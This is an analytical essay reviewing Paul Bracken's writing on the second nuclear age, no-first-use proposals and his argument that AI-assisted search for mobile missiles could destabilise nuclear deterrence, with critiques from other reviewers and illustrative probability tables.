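When asked whether the world might have been safer with Soviet communism, Bracken joked that he "would bring Brezhnev back in a minute". He credited the peace of the Cold War above all to two cautious bureaucracies. This view is hard to reconcile with Proud Prophet or with his first book, in which two such bureaucracies could have drifted into war. It is also hard to reconcile with a line Shaw quotes from the 2012 book, that "the superpowers didn't understand their own forces".

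Bracken worried that terrorists might carry out an ordinary attack, with rifles or a hijacked aircraft, while two nuclear states were already on alert. This concerned him more than the usual fear that terrorists will get hold of a nuclear weapon. He asked his audience to imagine the attacks of 11 September 2001 happening during the Cuban missile crisis, with armed B-52s circling near the Soviet border. He also cited the historian Lawrence Freedman's argument that al-Qaeda had meant to draw the United States into a larger war. Bracken knew of no Cold War terrorist attack designed to start a war between the superpowers.

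Two later crises between India and Pakistan bear on part of this argument. The attack on India's parliament in December 2001 led both countries to mobilise their armies for months, and an attack on tourists in Kashmir in April 2025 led to several days of air and missile strikes. These cases show that terrorism can start a crisis between nuclear states, but both times the two governments stopped well short of using nuclear weapons, which suggests they were more cautious than Bracken expected.

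### Whether nuclear weapons are useful

Bracken insists that a country can use nuclear weapons without firing them. North Korea, he told the Carnegie audience, uses them every day to get outside support for its failing economy. If Iran had the bomb, it could drive Israelis into shelters just by putting its forces on alert. Israel would find this intolerable, even though an analyst might conclude that deterrence had worked.

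Bracken gave other examples of what he calls innovation. India planned fast conventional attacks that would stay below the nuclear threshold. Pakistan answered with short-range nuclear weapons, partly so that India would fear a breakdown of Pakistani command and control. Israel was moving part of its arsenal to submarines.

Shaw mainly criticizes Bracken for mixing the physical effects of nuclear weapons with political ones, and for attributing great political influence to them without explaining how it works. He says Bracken's claim that "no one would have taken [France] seriously" without the bomb is factually wrong. If other tools could produce the same political effects, a country might not need nuclear weapons.

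Bracken does offer an explanation in *Paul Bracken's "The Second Nuclear Age"* (2013), a short piece for a book blog. He argues that after China tested its first bomb in 1964, President Johnson and McNamara escalated the Vietnam War in small steps because they had to consider what a Chinese intervention might lead to, even if China never planned one. The argument is plausible, but China had sent a huge army into Korea in 1950, before it had the bomb, and the memory of that could also have made Johnson careful. North Korea's case has a similar problem because its artillery can reach Seoul. Shaw's objection stands in part, because Bracken shows that nuclear weapons influence other governments but not how much of the influence comes from the weapons.

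### Did nonproliferation fail or buy time?

Bracken has given slightly different estimates of how much time the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained. In 2003 he wrote that the strategists behind it had hoped for five or ten years and got nearly twenty-five, which he considered a good record for any government policy. But he thought the system had failed and needed a replacement. At the Carnegie Council he guessed that it had "bought 10 or 20 years". He attributed the spread of nuclear weapons to much deeper forces rather than to a weakening treaty.

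In his New York Times review, *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2013), Bill Keller largely agreed with Bracken but wished the book had discussed the countries that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes, such as South Africa, Libya and Ukraine. These cases matter because the natural causes Bracken describes should have been at work there too. Shaw thought Bracken paid too little attention to the danger that one new nuclear state would lead to several more.

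Nonproliferation policy also has a better record than Bracken allows. The physicist Joe Levinger, reviewing Bracken for the American Physical Society, dates the newer nuclear states to 1966 (Israel), 1974 (India), 1998 (Pakistan) and 2006 (North Korea), which makes four in forty years. In 2025 Bracken still counted nine nuclear states, although he expected the number to rise. The policy did not stop determined governments, and the existing nuclear powers have not disarmed. But if fear and nationalism push countries towards the bomb as strongly as Bracken argues, something has held most of them back, and American protection and the treaty are the obvious candidates.

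Bracken told the Carnegie audience that he fully supported American antinuclear policies and that his only objection was that they were not working. He also rejected the academic argument that the world would be stable if everyone had the bomb. His advice on what the United States should say in public is inconsistent. In November 2012 he called it misguided to continue "the charade that nuclear weapons are useless". Two months later, in the blog piece, he listed the belief that nuclear weapons have little utility among the myths it was "quite useful" to maintain, along with eventual disarmament and India's joining the Nonproliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. Perhaps he meant that diplomats should repeat the myths and military planners should ignore them, but he does not say so.

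### No first use and the missing ladder

Bracken's most specific proposal is that the United States should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but guarantee to use them second, as punishment for any country that used one against anyone. "I don't care who it is," he said at the Carnegie Council.

Levinger, a Quaker who had worked on the wartime atomic project, accepted the promise but rejected the guarantee. If Pakistan fired a small nuclear weapon at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, the United States would have to attack Pakistan over a war in which nobody had attacked Americans, or else show that the guarantee was empty. A guarantee is also a prearranged response, and Bracken had warned in his first book how dangerous those can be in a crisis. The promise has a drawback too, because some American allies count on the possibility of first use to deter a conventional invasion.

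His other proposals are more general. He wanted arms control to move beyond American and Russian missile counts. He said he had learned at a business school that most bankrupt companies fail because they don't change when their environment does. According to Kirkus Reviews (2012), he wanted agreements among many countries and thought it would be refreshing if one did not start with the United States. He also called for more realistic nuclear war games, and for plans to use the shock of a future nuclear catastrophe to win tighter limits or even abolition. On Iran, according to Keller, he concluded that a preventive war would be more dangerous than an Iranian bomb. Levinger found few specific policies in the book, though he admitted to having few himself. He also regretted that Bracken had left out the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which he considered an important success.

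The largest gap, which Bracken pointed out himself, is the lack of a replacement for Kahn's escalation ladder. He had argued that Cold War terms such as deterrence and containment no longer fitted. But in *The Challenge of Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age* (2013), his interview with Second Line of Defense, he said he had "wasted" weeks trying to build ladders for the twenty-first century and could not convince himself they were worthwhile.

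He did not explain why, though the truel suggests a reason. Kahn's ladder assumes two sides that can each see how far the other has climbed. With three or more, a step meant to warn one rival may look to another like preparation for an attack. Bracken expected governments to learn the new rules through crises, as they had in the Cold War. He thought the superpowers had been lucky that their first crises were fairly mild.

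In the interview, Bracken described a crisis that begins with a Chinese move against a disputed island. Japan and the United States would have to respond, and China might then start moving nuclear weapons around. In *Beware of 2nd Nuclear Age* (2013), a newspaper article from the same month, he pointed out that American satellites would easily see China's mobile missiles and submarines going on alert. He treated that visibility as a way for China to send a signal.

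## From business data to AI: how Bracken came to write on the tracking of mobile missiles

By 2016 Bracken saw the visibility of mobile missiles more as a weakness than as a way to send a signal. A mobile missile travels on a truck with no concrete to protect it, so it is safe only while the enemy doesn't know where it is.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 42 Scud missiles at Israel from trucks. Bracken (2020) writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that American aircraft promptly destroyed nearly all of Iraq's fixed targets but could never find the mobile missiles, and that other governments noticed. Russia and China now have many mobile missiles, and North Korea, India and Pakistan rely on them.

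### From "cyber" to AI

Bracken first made the argument in "The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability", published in the journal *Orbis* in spring 2016. In the abstract, he argues that big data analytics and computer vision, combined with drones and precision weapons, are making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and better". He summarised the article in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, but does not mention AI there. He calls data analytics the "linchpin technology" and uses "cyber" for almost any digital tool, including the licence-plate readers in police cars.

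Bracken's 2020 report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, keeps the slogan, but AI now appears in the subtitle, and he assigns it most of the tasks he had given to data analytics. In the September 2026 essay, he calls AI "the standout exemplar" of the technologies changing war, and his list of moving targets includes aircraft carriers, satellites, submarines and groups of leaders. Over these ten years, his argument changed less than his name for the tools. Yale University Press has announced another book by Bracken, *New War Machines*, for 2026.

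The nuclear half of that argument goes back to Kahn. *On Thermonuclear War* has a section called "Problems of Mobile Systems", which Bracken cites in his 2016 summary. Bracken's own 2020 list has eleven problems, including high running costs, thin-skinned vehicles, saboteurs and the need for constant communication.

He had worked on one of them. In 1977 Bracken, Kahn, Frank Armbruster and John Thomas wrote a Hudson study of how well the United States had guarded its nuclear weapons since 1945. It is one of the few pieces of Bracken's work at Hudson that carry a date. They found that the more serious an accident was, the less likely headquarters was to hear about it, because a report would count against the officers in charge.

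### Why mobile missiles need more communication

A missile in a silo needs one message, the order to fire, which can reach it through a buried cable. The crew of a mobile missile also needs orders on where to go, when to leave and which roads to take. Each new position changes which targets are in range, so the crew needs new aiming data. Fuel, spare parts and technicians have to be waiting at the destination. Most of these messages go by radio, because a rival who sees engineers laying cable learns where the missile will fire from.

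Warheads add more traffic because most countries store them apart from the missiles in peacetime, under a separate unit with its own commanders, and the two units have to find each other. Russia keeps warheads on its mobile intercontinental missiles even in peacetime, so Bracken is wrong when he writes at one point that no country does this with its mobile missiles.

When a truck slides into a ditch or a bridge turns out to be too low, the crew and headquarters start calling back and forth. Rehearsals would reduce the number of calls, but governments cut back on them because they cost money and wear out the vehicles. A badly rehearsed force therefore makes the most calls in a real crisis, when rivals are listening most closely.

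This is the best-supported part of Bracken's argument because it draws on what the United States learned from moving nuclear missiles around Europe. He slightly overstates his case in saying that such problems kept the United States from relying on mobile missiles at home, since by his own account cost and opposition in Utah stopped the most serious plan, the MX.

### Touchpoints and value chains

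Bracken drew the other half of his argument from business. He taught a course called Technology and Global Strategy at Yale's management school, and while writing the 2020 report he visited a PepsiCo office in Texas to discuss robots that check supermarket shelves. He thought companies had more experience than armies in reorganising around digital technology.

In marketing, a touchpoint is any contact between a company and a customer, such as an advertisement or a visit to a shop. In Bracken's version, the missile is the customer and a foreign intelligence service is the company. Touchpoints include a satellite photograph, a crew member's phone, and a traffic camera that catches a fuel truck. He drew a diagram of twenty kinds of touchpoint, only four of which existed in the Cold War, when information was usually two to four days old by the time anyone could use it.

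None of these signals has to be reliable alone. Suppose a launcher could be in any of a thousand places, and three independent signals are each ten times more likely if it is in one particular place than if it is elsewhere. Together they raise the odds on that place from about one in a thousand to about even. (These numbers are an illustration, not Bracken's.) But if a single decoy produced all three signals, they count as only one, and the odds rise only to about one in a hundred.

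In Bracken's account, AI combines different kinds of data. It can pick out a launcher's shape in drone video, match the video with phone records, learn a unit's normal movements and direct the next drone to the most likely spot. He no longer finds the scale of the task daunting. He cites official American figures for a search through some 500 million phone and message records to follow about 50 suspects, and guesses that perhaps 20,000 people work on missiles in a country like North Korea or Pakistan.

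His favourite example is car insurance. In the 2016 version, insurers fit cars with small sensors that record speed, hard braking and left turns. They score each driver on risk, the chance of an accident, and importance, the likely size of the claim. Bracken gives each missile the same two scores. Its risk is the chance of finding it in a given spot, and its importance depends on its payload and how quickly it can move.

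By 2026 the sensor is a phone app that customers install in return for a discount. Bracken says the insurer can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving, and how someone's driving changes after an hour at a pub. An intelligence service that knew a missile unit this well would notice when the unit did something unusual.

The example explains the method well but makes tracking missiles look too easy. Drivers agree to be tracked and get paid for it, while missile crews are under orders to prevent it. Errors are also more serious, because an attacker who misses one launcher in twenty may lose a city, while an insurer that misjudges one driver in twenty still makes money.

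A value chain is the series of steps by which a firm turns what it buys into what it sells. Bracken's chain for hunting missiles has five steps: collect the data, combine them, assess the result, send it to commanders and weapons, and act. One slow step can waste the gains in the others. By the early 2000s American cruise missiles were extremely accurate, but in Afghanistan it could take 24 to 48 hours to hit a target after finding it, because officials in Washington had to review the strike. By then the target had often left. Simpler reviews and shared databases cut the delay to an hour or less. Bracken expects AI to speed up the hunt for missiles in the same way, which would bring the tight coupling he described in 1983 to the side hunting the missiles.

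He also uses max-min theory, a model from his first discipline, operations research. The mathematician John Danskin set it out in 1967. In it, each side's moves are investments made over years. One country builds a force, and its rival sees that force and divides its own money between accuracy (hitting a target) and search (finding it). The first country should therefore choose the force that will do best after the rival's best reply. In the Cold War accuracy was the better investment, since doubling it made a warhead four times as lethal, while extra money for search bought little. Bracken thinks spending on search now yields much more, and he complains that academic models of deterrence leave search out.

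### How good the tracking would have to be

The calculation below is also an illustration that does not come from Bracken. A country has 20 launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | about one in a million |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
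| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A 90% success rate against each launcher would be astonishing by the standard of 1991, yet at least one of 20 launchers would probably survive. Even at 99%, the attacker runs an 18% risk of retaliation. With 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all at that rate falls from 82% to 37%, which helps explain why Bracken thinks threatened countries will build more missiles.

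The launchers' fates may not be independent, since a spy who steals the dispersal plan could expose all of them and one good deception could hide them all. If the 90% case were all or nothing, the attacker would have a 90% chance of destroying all twenty missiles and a 10% chance of facing all of them. The expected number of survivors would still be two, but a reckless leader might find the gamble more tempting.

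An attacker needs to track mobile launchers only after an alert has sent them out. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attack could hit them without tracking. The attacker would also have to intercept any missiles that survived, and pimpale puts American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit.

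### Dispersal as a provocation

Bracken also expects most of the danger to come in a crisis. A country with a small mobile force can leave its missiles bunched at their bases, where they are easy to destroy, or send them out, which looks like preparation for war. A country doesn't face this choice with missiles in silos or submarines at sea, because they are always ready.

He thinks a first strike has become more believable partly because it might not need nuclear weapons. Accurate conventional missiles or armed drones can wreck a missile truck. In the 2016 summary he describes an attacker that starts with conventional strikes and keeps nuclear ones in reserve, perhaps with an ultimatum. The other government doesn't know how good the attacker's tracking is, so its leaders might act on an unfounded fear.

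The 2020 report breaks dispersal into steps. A government sends out the missiles, sends out the warheads, brings the two closer together, mounts the warheads, releases the unlocking codes and finally predelegates authority to fire. This is the kind of escalation ladder Bracken had given up on in 2013, though it covers only one type of weapon.

A rival with good sensors might see every step, so a government could take the first few to bargain. Bracken thinks a North Korean leader who would never fire a nuclear missile might well disperse some. He adds that South Africa's strategy in the 1980s was to move its six bombs where American intelligence would notice.

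According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody knows how a rival would react. The nearest precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States sent bombers to other airfields, including Boston's civilian airport, and kept some in the air. The Soviet Union did not attack, but it also couldn't find the bombers. Bracken worries about a rival that can find the missiles and thinks it has only hours to act on that information.

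### The war scare of 1983

Bracken's precedent for all this is the Soviet war scare of 1983. American missiles had become more accurate, many carried several warheads that could each hit a different silo, and Reagan was planning missile defences. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute summary, these advances together gave the United States a theoretical chance of a successful first strike for the first time since the 1950s. The 2020 report adds another advance, the navy's growing ability to find Soviet submarines.

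Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of an attack since 1981, in an operation called RYaN. Its officers in Western capitals watched for clues such as lights burning late in government ministries. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, reported on the Soviet reaction. Bracken relies on a 1990 review by a presidential advisory board and on a CIA history. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

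The case supports his claim that a first-strike threat can be dangerous even when it exists only on paper, since the missile defences were years from working, if they would ever work. It fits less well with the 2020 report's remark that all the serious crises of the Cold War came before always-ready missiles took over from bombers in the early 1960s.

RYaN also shows the danger of weak signals, though Bracken doesn't use it that way. Gordievsky later described officers who didn't believe their own alarming reports but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Additional reports of that kind could only have made an attack look more likely.

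### Arms races and China's arsenal

Cold War arsenals grew mainly in response to the growth of the other side's, but Bracken expects new arsenals to grow because rivals are getting better at searching for missiles. Countries will find it hard to measure how good their rivals' searching has become, since satellite photographs can show how many silos a country has but not what software its data centres run.

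A country that tracks one rival's mobile missiles can't easily avoid alarming others. The United States wants to find North Korea's missiles, but China and Russia know it could use the same sensors to find theirs. Bracken expects both to feel threatened and to respond.

In 2020 Bracken cited a Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China's nuclear forces would double within a decade, and suggested that Beijing might be reacting to AI-directed search. The forecast was too low. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024. It expected over 1,000 by 2030.

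Bracken's explanation is harder to confirm. China has also built some 300 new silos, which good satellites can find. China may have stopped trusting mobile missiles to survive, as he would expect, or it may want a larger force that can fire quickly.

Bracken's advice comes from Kahn, who argued in 1960 that the real purpose of arms control was to "buy time", even if nobody yet knew what to do with it. Bracken admits that he has no strategy for keeping the new technologies out of nuclear rivalry. But he thinks the United States should neither give up the search for mobile missiles, which would mean accepting that North Korea can devastate it, nor pursue an all-out search, which would almost certainly start an arms race with China and Russia.

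### Can the hider keep up?

The obvious objection is that the hider can take countermeasures, and Bracken himself supplies much of the evidence. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, its physicists wore false beards and hats, and guards kept the car park at the test site from filling up. American intelligence missed the preparations. Uber showed city regulators phantom cars that vanished when the regulators tried to hail one. A government can build decoy launchers, dig tunnels, shut down phone networks or use AI to generate false images for a rival's AI to find.

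Bracken replies that those who hunt missiles and those who hide them adapt to each other. In the 1950s some people argued against spy satellites because camouflage would fool them, and governments rightly built them anyway. Hiding can also backfire, since a country that switches off its phone network may cut off some of its own commanders.

This is an answer to the view that a good decoy will end the contest, but it doesn't show that the side searching for missiles is winning. Satellites found the silos, but three decades later they couldn't find Scuds in the Iraqi desert. Bracken says the American, Chinese and Russian programmes are highly secret, so his evidence that search is improving comes mostly from shops, taxis and insurers.

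As a result, a leader could trust the tracking too much. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns of a coming crisis of overconfidence about AI in nuclear affairs. In the calculation above, a leader who believes the success rate is 99% when it is really 90% would expect an 82% chance of escaping retaliation but have only a 12% chance.

### What Bracken means by AI, and who controls it

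In the 2026 essay, Bracken defines AI broadly as computer systems doing tasks that would typically require human intelligence, and the 2020 glossary has nearly the same definition. The definition covers both a licence-plate reader and a system that plans a whole search, so his claims about "AI" are hard to test until he names an application.

In the 2020 report, Bracken has two main concerns about human control. Automation removes the slow manual procedures that used to give people time to think, and political leaders may approve systems they don't understand. He wants a senior political leader to stay in the chain, as Eisenhower did when he insisted on approving every flight of the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. Bracken concedes that this was no guarantee, since the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, just before a summit meeting.

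He warns that AI, like rigid procedures and groupthink, "could mishandle the situation". But the report's argument does not involve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The AI he describes generally does what its owners want, and the danger comes from how a frightened rival responds. In the 2026 essay he lists autonomous weapons, lasers, stealth, "superintelligent machines" and data centres among the technologies changing war.

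Much of the debate about AI and nuclear weapons concerns a different risk, which comes from putting AI into the nuclear chain of command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that doing so brings both opportunities and risks. A government that kept AI out of its own chain of command would still face Bracken's problem if a rival used AI to look for its missiles.
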